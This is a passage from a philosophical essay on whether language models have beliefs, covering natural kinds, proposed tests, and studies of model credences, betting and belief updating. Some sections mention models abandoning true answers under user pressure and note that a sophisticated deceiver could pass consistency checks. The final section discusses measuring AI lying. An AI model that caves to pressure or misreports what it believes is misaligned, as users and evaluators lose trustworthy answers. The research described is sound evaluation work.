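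| it takes this to be true, as we do? | No. None of the clauses is about experience. |

A list like this also gives critics something definite to challenge. They can test whether the assistant uses the fact when planning routes, or point out an inference that readers are likely to draw but the list omits.

Finally, neither researchers who stipulate a new meaning nor their critics should use a definition to settle the question people were asking with the old word. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects to theorists who build a speaker's intentions into the definition of linguistic competence and then exclude language models "by definitional fiat". Leighton recommends asking in what sense, and for which purposes, models take part in language. The same advice applies to belief. A researcher who has shown that the assistant has belief₁ about Paris can tell a traveller to expect a hotel there,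 but neither that result nor a critic's definition settles whether the assistant takes the claim about the hotel to be true in the way the traveller does.

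## What would make these states an explanatory kind

Suppose researchers have tested the travel assistant on 1,000 facts. For each fact, they found an internal state that met the five-clause definition of belief, and the assistant kept to its answer when a user insisted on a wrong one. They want to conclude that the assistant will also keep to its other beliefs under pressure, including beliefs about places they haven't tested. Anyone may stipulate that all these states are "beliefs", but doing so doesn't make the untested states resemble the tested ones.

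### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even a perfectly clear definition may be useless for this sort of conclusion. If the first 1,000 emeralds we examine are green, we reasonably conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invented the word "grue". According to the university notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, an object is grue if and only if

- it is green and someone has observed it before now, or
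- it is blue and nobody has observed it before now.

All 1,000 emeralds are grue as well as green, so by the same reasoning we could conclude that all emeralds are grue, which would make the ones still in the ground blue. The two arguments have the same form and use the same evidence, but only the one about green is any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes from this that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. "Green" is projectible, unlike "grue", because we can rely on what we learn from observed green things when we meet new ones.

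A similar word is easy to invent for language models. A state is a "grelief" if researchers have tested it and it stands up to pressure, or if they haven't tested it and it gives way. The 1,000 tested states are all greliefs, so generalising from them predicts that every untested state will give way. As a stipulation, this is as legitimate as the five-clause definition. Nobody would propose it seriously, but researchers could make a similar definition by accident. If they build a definition around states about capital cities, it may also cover states about plants or arithmetic that have little in common with the ones they studied.

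Goodman explained the difference by saying that "green" is more entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. "Belief" is also very well entrenched, but people have used it to predict one another and other animals. That record gives us some reason to try the word on language models, but it doesn't show how well the word will work there.

### Clusters and causes

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces the problem to John Locke, who held that nature makes things similar and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Suppose we call any heavy yellow metal "gold", and the samples we have tested resist rust because of their microstructure. We can expect the next sample to resist rust only if we have reason to think its microstructure is similar, and an arbitrary definition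 gives us no such reason. Boyd concludes that categories have to fit the causal structure of the world if we want to use them for prediction and explanation.

Boyd's own account is that many kinds are clusters of properties that often occur together because some mechanism makes them do so. He calls such mechanisms homeostatic, and says the unity of the cluster is "causal rather than conceptual". Biological species are his main example. Nothing in the meaning of "American robin" connects an orange breast with blue eggs, but someone who sees an orange-breasted robin on its nest can expect blue eggs, partly because interbreeding keeps the features of a species together. Individual birds may lack some of the features. Some populations are also halfway between an old species and a new one, and he thinks a definition that drew a sharp line through them would hide how species form. A kind that included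 a model's belief-like states could have borderline members too, so it is no objection that the 0.9 threshold in the five-clause definition is a convention.

Boyd accepts that people can define some categories more or less as they like, such as "fish fork", about which hardly anyone draws inductive conclusions. He contrasts these with "gene", which biologists use to explain things and have to redefine as they learn more. A researcher who wants "belief" to work like "gene" must therefore be willing to revise the five clauses if experiments don't support them.

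Khalidi (2018), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, argues that a kind has core causal properties that produce its other properties, and that there is not always a mechanism keeping the properties together. A gold atom, for example, has 79 protons, and this leads to many of the metal's other properties without any further process to maintain them. In practice, if we find robust and surprising generalisations about a category, we can suspect that it marks a real division in nature.

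By this standard, researchers could show that a model's states form a kind before they knew why the states were alike. Boyd's standard is harder to meet because it also requires a mechanism. But without knowing the mechanism behind a generalisation, researchers can't tell whether it will still hold after the next change in how companies train their models.

### Is human belief a kind?

Human belief can serve as the standard for whether states in models belong to the same kind only if it is itself a kind, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. In his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs*, Posłajko argues that beliefs exist but aren't real. He means that it is often true that someone believes something, but that "belief" doesn't pick out a natural kind. He answers critics of the book in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*.

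Posłajko thinks believers are more like valves than predators. Both valves and predators are defined by what they do, but valves have little in common beyond that definition, while predators apparently share many features besides hunting other animals. He also compares believers to heads of state. Some presidents are ceremonial figures and others are close to being dictators, so we learn little about one by studying others. It is still true that they are all heads of state, and knowing this is useful for some purposes, such as planning a diplomatic reception.

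One of Posłajko's reasons is that psychologists haven't converged on criteria for detecting beliefs and use the category in several different theoretical roles. This suggests that the word covers several mechanisms. Another reason is that a belief on its own predicts little. In an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may plunge in joyfully if they like cold water. We also make allowances for weakness of will, odd desires and unusual background assumptions. He concludes that believing the sea is cold involves very little beyond saying so or nodding at the right moments.

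Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, doubts that people would rely so heavily on the category of belief if it predicted nothing. A detective who wants to trick a suspect into incriminating himself has to keep track of what the suspect does and doesn't know. Even if psychologists apply "belief" inconsistently, it doesn't follow that detectives do.

Zawidzki also argues that the mechanism behind belief could be natural selection rather than a piece of cognitive machinery. Following Dennett, he suggests that selection tends to produce well-designed animals, whose behaviour makes sense given certain beliefs and desires, whatever goes on in their brains. Similarly, birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that birds don't have to represent.

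The mechanism could also be social. Zawidzki takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats ascribing a belief as holding someone to a set of commitments. A man who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is also committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people will object if he denies it. On this view, such pressure shapes people until what they say and do is consistent. Zawidzki notes the odd consequence that if a friend tells us his team will lose and then bets on it to win, we don't have to conclude that we were wrong about his belief. We can ask him to explain himself or change the bet. A woman who infers from her symptoms that she has COVID has no such option when her test comes back negative.

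Posłajko can't see how a role that isn't meant to explain behaviour causally can also be rich enough to predict it. Curry defends a view like Zawidzki's by arguing that correct belief ascriptions lead to many successful predictions. Posłajko answers that an ascription can be correct without being projectible, as "head of state" shows. He adds that much of our success in predicting people may come from processes that don't use the concept of belief.

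Wright's example seems weaker than Posłajko suggests. A lion that has just eaten may ignore a zebra, so "it's a predator" isn't enough to predict what it will do, but "predator" is still projectible. Likewise, "she believes the sea is cold" may let us predict a good deal once we know whether she likes cold water. The detective is a better example for Zawidzki than everyday conversation, because the trick depends on getting the suspect's belief right. But one sort of success doesn't show that all beliefs are alike, and Posłajko considers the question empirically open.

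### Could training hold a cluster together?

Zawidzki remarks that we can predict a chess program's moves by treating it as wanting to win, and that this works because of what its programmers did. One could extend his argument to language models by proposing that training explains why we can predict them in a similar way. Zawidzki doesn't draw this inference himself, but it is based on what he says about selection, social commitments and chess.

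A model needs the fact that Paris is the capital of France to answer quizzes, plan trips and translate. Because it has a limited number of weights, storing the fact once and using it everywhere may reduce its errors more than learning each use separately. The network that learned modular addition shows that training can produce this kind of reuse on a small scale. If training often does so in large models, accuracy, agreement between paraphrases and use in planning would occur together because they all depend on one stored fact.

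Later training could add something like social pressure. If a model puts Cleveland north of Columbus in one sentence and south of it in the next, a human rater can mark the answer down, and training then adjusts the weights. A user who complains about the same contradiction after the model's release normally affects only that conversation.

Training rewards a model for its output, so a set of separate shortcuts would earn the same reward as a single stored fact if both produced the same text. Training might also hold together a cluster of states that track common opinion instead of truth.

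A further but limited worry is that training ends. Animals of one species go on interbreeding, whereas a finished model's weights normally stay fixed, so if an engineer edits what the model has stored about Paris, no process will restore it. But Boyd requires only that a mechanism bring the properties together. They can stay together after training ends, just as coins struck from the same die still match after the die breaks.

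Even so, "training" is too vague an answer. Companies train their models on different text and reward them for different things, and whether this counts as one mechanism depends on how finely we describe it. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind. Training also produces nearly everything a model does, including its mistakes and its role play. A useful hypothesis would connect a particular feature of training with a particular cluster. It might predict that models trained without human feedback will be just as accurate about geography but will contradict themselves more often.

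### A kind that people and models share

Some accounts of human belief set a standard that language models almost certainly don't meet. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes one by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who treat several quirks of human psychology as essential to belief: people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when they meet evidence against them, and hold them more strongly as time passes or as the same thought recurs. Probably nothing in a language model feels bad about counterevidence, and a model with fixed weights doesn't become surer of a fact while nobody is using it.

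Shevlin thinks this is a sensible standard for understanding human cognition. But someone who wants to understand intelligent systems more broadly could look for a higher-level kind that includes both human beliefs and the states in language models that lead people to ascribe beliefs to them. He compares this with the study of vision. Vertebrates detect light with a type of cell whose voltage becomes more negative in response, while insects and molluscs can use another type whose voltage shifts the opposite way. A biologist who studies only vertebrate vision may treat the first type as essential, but one who studies vision in all animals needs a more abstract account that covers both.

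The comparison shows that a difference in mechanism doesn't rule out a shared kind. But besides an abstract definition of vision, biologists have findings that hold across very different eyes. For example, in any simple eye that forms an image through a small hole, a smaller hole gives a sharper but dimmer image, whatever cells lie behind it. The higher-level kind Shevlin proposes would need similar findings about belief, and he doesn't claim to have any yet. He allows that the search may fail, or lead back to the interpretivist's broad notion of belief.

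If the kind is broad enough for language models, it might also include chess computers. Shevlin replies that a kind covering people and chess computers would probably be too general to explain much about people or language models. A chess computer's states concern only the game, and it can't use them for anything else. A language model has states about almost every subject people write about, can combine them to reach new conclusions, and can use them to guide action when it works as an agent. The range of subjects seems the weakest of these reasons for separating the two, since an encyclopedia covers more than any person knows. The ability to combine states is more important because researchers can generalise about it, for instance by asking whether a model that learns a new fact about Paris will use it together with everything else it has stored about France.

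Shevlin also doubts that belief has sharp boundaries even in people. Patients with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but often don't work out who did it or why. Andy Egan suggests that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. We could therefore place each state on several scales, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it enters into inferences and how much emotion it carries. A political conviction and a belief about where someone left their glasses would score very differently, and a model's states might differ from both.

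Placing these states on a set of scales is a good way to describe how they differ without arguing over what to call them. But anything can be placed on scales, so the scales would show that the states form a kind only if a state's position on some of them helped us predict its position on others.

### Six tests

Witold Hensel, whose objection Posłajko discusses, warns that people who call belief a kind can protect the claim from any evidence. Some used to hold that beliefs were sentences in a language of thought. If that theory fails, they can say belief is still a kind and they were only mistaken about its nature. Language model researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance which results would count against their claim.

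| Test | If the states form a kind | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Do the properties occur together? | States that are accurate also tend to survive rewording, guide plans and stand up to pressure. | Each property varies independently of the others. |
| Do findings carry over to new tasks? | What researchers learn from quizzes about cities also holds for route planning and for plants. | Every new task or subject needs its own rule. |
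| Does one mechanism explain the properties? | The same kind of process stores and retrieves many different facts. | Unrelated processes happen to produce similar answers. |
| Does changing the state change behaviour as predicted? | Lowering the number for Paris redirects travellers and leaves unrelated facts alone. | The edit affects only one form of words, or disturbs everything. |
| Does belief come apart from supposition, pretence and reports of others' views? | Only what the model treats as true guides its advice about the real world. | The model uses the same state in the same way in all these cases. |
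| Do simpler descriptions predict less well? | Ascribing beliefs predicts answers that a rule about common phrases gets wrong. | The rule about common phrases predicts just as well. |

Suppose, in the first test, that 80% of a model's states survive rewording, 80% guide its plans and 80% stand up to pressure. If the three properties were independent, about 51% of the states would have all three (0.8³ = 0.512) and fewer than 1% would have none (0.2³ = 0.008). If the properties always went together, 80% would have all three and 20% none. Real results will probably lie between these extremes, and the more closely the properties go together, the more we can learn about a state by checking only one of them.

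If researchers count a state only when it meets every clause of the definition, they will always find accuracy and use together, because the definition requires both. They should instead pick out states by one property and test for the others, including at least one that the definition leaves out, such as stability under pressure. They should also compare facts that are about equally common in the training text. A model may do well on every test for famous facts and badly for obscure ones, and how often the text mentions each fact would then explain the pattern without appeal to belief.

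The mechanism test matters more to Boyd than to Khalidi. If states about cities and states about plants work differently but share many surprising properties, Khalidi could still count them as one kind. Boyd could look for a mechanism at a higher level, just as biologists study vision as a whole even though it involves two types of light-detecting cell. Failing this test alone is therefore fairly weak evidence against a kind, but the failure is more serious if findings also don't carry over from one group of states to the other.

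If a model failed to separate belief from supposition, that would mainly be a reason not to call its states "beliefs". For example, a traveller might say, "Suppose the capital of France were Lyon. Where would the president live?" and then ask for a ticket to the real capital. A model that distinguishes the two attitudes should answer "Lyon" and book a train to Paris. If it books a train to Lyon, and keeps making mistakes like this, its states might still be alike in many ways and support good predictions. But they would form a broader kind, something like "content the model is currently using", and "belief" would be a misleading name for it. A few states in between belief and supposition wouldn't matter much, since people have them too.

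### What each result would mean for the word

To show that people and models share a kind, researchers would need findings that carry over from one to the other. To test whether Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim about recurring thoughts carries over, they could repeat a sentence in a model's context and see whether the number for its truth goes up. Even if it did, the model might only be copying a pattern in human writing. Better evidence would come from findings that people's writing doesn't reveal, or that follow from the problem of keeping track of the world.

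If human beliefs and these states in language models belong to one explanatory kind, we would have a good reason to use "belief" for both, much as biologists use "vision" for both insects and people. On the view that the word has always referred to whatever kind human beliefs belong to, it might already cover the models' states. But if the shared kind leaves out conscious experience, the traveller's question about taking things to be true will remain open.

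The states might instead form a kind found only in models, with regular properties of their own. For example, they could last for one conversation and then vanish, as Shevlin notes much of what a model picks up from a user does. Such a kind would serve engineers just as well, because a category can support explanation without having human members. A new name would be better, though, since "belief" would encourage people to expect the rest of human psychology. One of Chalmers's generalized attitudes would fit better than "quasi-belief", which doesn't pick out a type of internal state.

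Finally, these states may not form a single kind. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Jewellers still use the word, but a chemist who has analysed jadeite can't assume the results hold for nephrite. If "belief" in models is like "jade", researchers would need a separate term for each type of state. People could still say that the assistant believes Paris is the capital, as long as they didn't expect this to tell them much about its other beliefs.

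Posłajko adds that if belief has no hidden essence, we can ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims. He would require a robot to have plans and motivations of its own, so a mixture of a chatbot and a Roomba might not qualify. But if he is right that human beliefs don't form a kind, critics who fail to find one in language models can't conclude from this that the models have no beliefs.

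## Evidence from behaviour: does one hidden degree of belief predict many responses?

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a patient has kidney disease. If she is consistent, she will order a cheap test, refuse an even-money bet on the disease, and say "unlikely" if asked whether the patient has it. An observer who saw her order the test and refuse the bet could roughly work out her estimate and then predict her answer. If researchers can do the same with a language model, what they learn about its states from one task carries over to others, which is one criterion for an explanatory kind.

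Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Sixteen responses and one number

The study used 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, a model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, forecasting, it reads about a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average result will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

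Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for a decision but set its terms. Four gave a probability threshold for acting, four said how much worse a missed case would be than a false alarm, and four offered a bet. The terms matched. If a missed case costs *r* times as much as a false alarm, or a bet wins *r* points or loses one, then anyone who wants the best average result should act when the probability is above

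*t* = 1/(*r* + 1).

With *r* set at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A credence of 25% falls between the first two, so it predicts one decision when *r* is 2 and a different one when *r* is 4, however the prompt words the choice.

| The prompt gives | At 20% (*r* = 4) | At 33.3% (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a threshold | 0.25 is above 0.20, so act. | 0.25 is below 0.333, so don't act. |
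| costs | Not acting costs 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average and acting costs 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so act. | Not acting costs 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and acting costs 0.75, so don't act. |
| a bet | The average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so accept. | The average gain is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so decline. |

Nobody can observe a model's credence directly, so Smolin and Wilder treat it as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, with one value for each case, and infer it from the responses. For each yes-or-no decision they assume that

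logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*),

where *a* = 1 means that the model acts, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). They fit *α* and *β* once for each decision prompt and then keep them fixed for every case. Because *β* has to be positive, a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*, so this gives the threshold it really uses, which may differ from the one in the prompt. The size of *β* shows how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose *z* is 0.25 and the threshold the model uses is 20%. If *β* is 1, it acts 57% of the time, and if *β* is 10, it acts 95% of the time. With a threshold of 33.3%, those figures fall to 40% and 2%. The model's stated probability fixes the scale, because Smolin and Wilder assume that it equals *z* on average.

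Without such a restrictive formula, the test would show nothing, because a single number can encode any behaviour. Its first digit could give the answer to the first prompt, for example, and its second digit the answer to the second. In this formula, raising *z* can only push every response in the same direction. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, and the predictions were nearly identical.

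### Strong models and weak ones

They then checked whether *z* could predict responses they hadn't used to infer it. In cases set aside for testing, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. A weak model became only a little more likely to act as *z* rose, while strong models nearly always acted once *z* passed a threshold.

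Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases where a model gave all 16 answers in a readable form. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for GPT-5.6 Terra, so some of the weaker models may be less consistent than their scores suggest.

A harder test is to predict responses to a kind of prompt that played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for thresholds, costs and bets,

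logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)],

where *τ* is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. They fitted it to two of the three framings and predicted the third, then fitted it to two subjects and predicted the third, and finally changed the framing and the subject together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60–80% of the variation. Someone who had studied such a model's decisions about patients and experiments could therefore predict whether it would bet on Jamie being a werewolf, given some of its other decisions about Jamie. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

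Framing also affected the weaker models, many of which needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. That isn't necessarily incoherent, since a person who dislikes gambling would do the same. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. The framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model.

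For the best models, an observer may need only the stated probability instead of sixteen responses. Measured by how far the score exceeded 0.5, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. If the other responses together scored 0.90, for example, the stated probability would score at least 0.86. It predicted the behaviour of weak models much less well.

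### What a stated probability leaves out

A stated probability can be accurate and still omit information the model has. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses the illness in 20 patients, and 12 of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 18 of the other 80. The diagnoses separated ill patients from healthy ones better than the probabilities did, so the model must have used information in its diagnoses that its probabilities left out.

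In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in four medical tasks, asking DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions contained some information about who was ill that the probabilities did not. Using the decisions as well reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on *z*, which draws on all of a model's responses, and also found little extra information for capable models.

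Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability consistently moved a model's choices towards the actions that suit a sick patient. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one clearly failed. They prove that if a system passes both tests, nobody could tell it apart, on those cases, from a roughly rational agent who really holds the stated belief. They compare a pass to a failed attempt to falsify the model's report, because a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

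A model can pass both tests without obeying the laws of probability. Suppose half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30% chance of illness and non-smokers 10%. If it doesn't know whether a patient from the group smokes, it should give that patient a 20% chance. Models usually missed this kind of target by more than a simple statistical method trained on the data did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities weren't reliably closer.

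### Changing a credence

A credence should also change correctly when new evidence arrives. A doctor with a credence of 0.25 that a patient is ill puts the odds of illness at 1 to 3. If a test result is three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, she should multiply those odds by three under Bayes's theorem, which makes them even and raises her credence to 0.5.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. The rule of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation, which suggests that the probabilities used in the calculation were wrong. Similarly, a doctor who greatly overestimates a test's reliability will do better to discount its results than to apply Bayes's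 theorem to her mistaken figure.

Other results depend on the model and the setting. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayesian updating, even when they had only been pretrained. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but the probabilities they gave across conversations often broke basic rules of probability. They also failed to update accurately without step-by-step reasoning. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) inferred models' beliefs partly from the experiments they chose to run. It found that the models overreacted to new data, and that the first results replaced most of what they had assumed before.

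Dogmatic people update badly and still have beliefs, but bad updating limits what an observer can predict. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from responses to a fixed description of each case. Someone who knew that *z* was 0.25 for a patient couldn't reliably predict the model's responses after another test result without inferring *z* again.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Earlier work found a much wider gap between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models to forecast future events, then gave them market odds and an imaginary $100 to bet. No model chose the side favoured by its own forecast in more than 79% of its bets, and the two GPT models tested, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, chose the other side more often than not.

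Some of these bets may come from a misunderstanding of markets. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market price implies 80% should bet against it, because the market has overpriced it. A model that backs whichever outcome it rates as more likely would wrongly bet on the event. Pal and colleagues first tested the models on a fair coin, and most of them bet sensibly, but that test couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The models' bets were also quite consistent with one another under two different instructions about how much risk to take, so something systematic was guiding them, even if it wasn't the stated forecast.

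Two other experiments are harder to explain in this way. In one, models could use a search tool that always gave correct answers, but they were only moderately more likely to use it when their confidence was low. In the other, when a user told them they were wrong, they sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended answers they weren't confident in. Being well calibrated (for example, being right about 70% of the time when 70% confident) hardly predicted whether a model would act on its confidence. Being good at the task was a better predictor, which fits the trend Smolin and Wilder found.

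Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may be poor, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. *z* helps to separate these explanations. If a model's bets and searches all fit one number that differs from its stated confidence, the stated confidence was a bad measurement. If no single number fits them, the model probably had no stable confidence to measure. The best models in Smolin and Wilder's study are newer than GPT-4o, and one number fitted their responses well.

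Models may still do worse when the stakes are part of the task. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so that answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often had informative confidence but kept answering under heavy penalties when they should have abstained. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studied a chess-like game with hidden information and found that testing models on isolated positions overstated how well they did during real play by 28 points for one player and 41 for the other. Smolin and Wilder also used isolated cases, and they want future work to go beyond one-off decisions. Their current results are little evidence of how a model behaves after working on a task for hours.

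### One model, many instances

When a strong model's responses fit a credence of 0.25, the credence could belong to the trained model or to one instance of it. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, adds that it could belong to the model together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before a conversation. If two prompts produce characters who disagree, we could see the model as a platform that simulates several believers or as one believer with incoherent beliefs.

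To test part of this question, Smolin and Wilder gave 30 cases from each subject to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 and had them reason about each case five times without asking for a number. The reasoning differed each time. One attempt might focus on Jamie's silence, for example, and another on who accused whom. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

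They also used some of an instance's responses to predict others. Responses that followed the same reasoning usually gave better predictions, sometimes much better, but responses that followed different reasoning about the same case were still useful. Instances of one model therefore start with similar credences, which diverge as the instances reason. The trained model is the right thing to study for someone who wants to know how a model generally treats elderly patients, but someone relying on a particular conversation needs to know about the instance.

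An instance can also fail to maintain a commitment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, as in Twenty Questions. Their implicit target seemed to shift from turn to turn. A model can keep later answers consistent with reasoning that stays in its context, but it may not be able to do so with a choice it never wrote down.

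Conversations can also move an instance away from what the trained model usually says. Sokol and colleagues got some models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by first establishing that the user and the model were friends, and that friends trust each other. They got other models to give up 2 + 2 = 4 by having them admit some doubt about knowledge in general, then pressing them to be consistent with that admission. They conclude only that the claims they tested weren't *core* beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer a challenge because so much else depends on them, and not that the models lacked beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's method couldn't have detected this weakness, because none of their prompts put pressure on the model. A model's credence of 0.99 that Madrid is the capital could predict every travel plan it makes in a set of fresh conversations and still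 fall sharply when a user appeals to friendship.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it can be true. It often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker denies in the second half of the sentence what they implied in the first. If models recognise what is wrong with such sentences, that might seem to show that they understand how assertion and belief are connected.

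*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind, all spoken by a character called Robin. Like people, the models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences made little difference, which suggests the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. Their judgements also depended on whether Robin was asserting anything. When she was reading the first half from a school worksheet, the share of sentences the models accepted rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For ordinary sentences, the worksheet added only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

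To find the reasoning behind these verdicts, the researchers asked each model what Robin would say in various situations, and separately which situation she was probably in when she said something. A model that judged the sentence by thinking about Robin should give matching answers, but most didn't. For example, many models treated Robin as someone who would never say the sentence if she had good evidence of something and still believed the opposite, but they named that same situation as a possible explanation when she did say it. The mismatch became more common when the models reasoned first, and some mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the sentence.

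These judgements are about Robin's beliefs, so they don't show whether a model's own statements express beliefs. However, they show that good judgement about the word "believe" is weak evidence that those statements do, because a model can learn it from philosophical texts.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Paris is the capital of France, but as a language model I don't believe anything." It would be absurd for a person to say this. Someone who thinks chatbots lack beliefs in the ordinary sense can accept it from a chatbot, because on that view the first half isn't a full assertion. But if the chatbot meets a stipulated definition of believing that Paris is the capital of France, the second half is false under that definition. We therefore need to know which sense of "believe" the chatbot is using to tell whether it has contradicted itself.

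### Could a predictor with no beliefs do the same?

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and warn that models may form and revise these states quite differently from people.

The sceptic can point to a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, blood pressure and similar data. If a programmer adds a rule for thresholds, costs and bets, that one hidden number will perfectly predict all the calculator's decisions, including bets at odds it has never been given. Hardly anyone would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. Wilder accepts that predictability isn't enough for belief, and requires that we can predict a system by working out what a rational agent with certain beliefs would do. But the calculator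 meets that condition too, within its narrow task.

The interpretivist's reply about thermostats applies here too. We can predict the calculator's decisions from its formula without mentioning beliefs, but no short formula predicts the strong models' decisions across kidney disease, Werewolf and social science. This is a good reason to ascribe quasi-beliefs to them, but calling these beliefs still requires a theory of belief as an extra premise.

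The responses might also fit together without any shared state in the model. Suppose two separate programs learned from competent doctors, one only to estimate risks and the other only to make decisions. The first program's estimates would predict the second's decisions because both programs would respond to the same facts about the patient, such as old age and high blood pressure. Researchers could measure how much of the pattern arises this way by using one model's stated probabilities to predict another model's decisions. If that worked almost as well as using the same model's probabilities, we would learn more from the pattern about the cases than about the model.

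The experiment with repeated reasoning partly answers this worry. The patient stayed the same while the reasoning changed, and responses that followed the same reasoning still predicted one another better than responses that followed different reasoning. So something besides the patient's profile connects them. It might only be the written reasoning, which any capable reader would interpret the same way. In that case the instance's credence would depend partly on text in its context, much as Otto's beliefs are supposed to depend on his notebook.

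A model that had learned a separate habit for each kind of prompt should do badly when the framing changes, as the weak models did. The strong models' success makes this explanation less likely for them, but they could still have learned separate habits, since text about bets and thresholds is common. Behaviour alone can't show whether a single state inside the model causes all these responses.

### Telling a lie from a change of mind

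Whether models have stable beliefs also matters for measuring their honesty. Liars say what they don't believe, so a false statement isn't necessarily a lie. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, a test of lying that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that evaluators can elicit a model's beliefs and check its statements against them.

Without a stable belief, such a comparison can find lies where there are none. Suppose an evaluator asks a model a neutral yes-or-no question and treats the answer as its belief, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. If the model answers "yes" with probability *q* each time, and the situation has no effect on it at all, the two answers will still differ with probability

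2*q*(1 − *q*).

For a model with no settled view, *q* is 0.5 and half of its answers will look like lies. This falls to 18% at *q* = 0.9 and about 2% at *q* = 0.99. Evaluators can reduce the problem by repeating the neutral question and excluding cases where the answers vary. The finding that strong models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well is also somewhat reassuring, although those tasks gave the models no reason to hide what they believed.

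Repeating the question doesn't account for the difference between a model and its instances. The neutral answer comes from one conversation and the suspected lie from another, where the model may have reached a different view by reasoning or given in to pressure. Suppose a model says in fresh conversations that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but agrees with an insistent user that it is Barcelona. The evaluator could stay in the second conversation and ask the model to book a train for a visit to the Spanish parliament. If it books a train to Madrid, it probably said something it didn't believe. If it books one to Barcelona, the user has changed the state that guides its actions, and calling its answer a lie would be a mistake.

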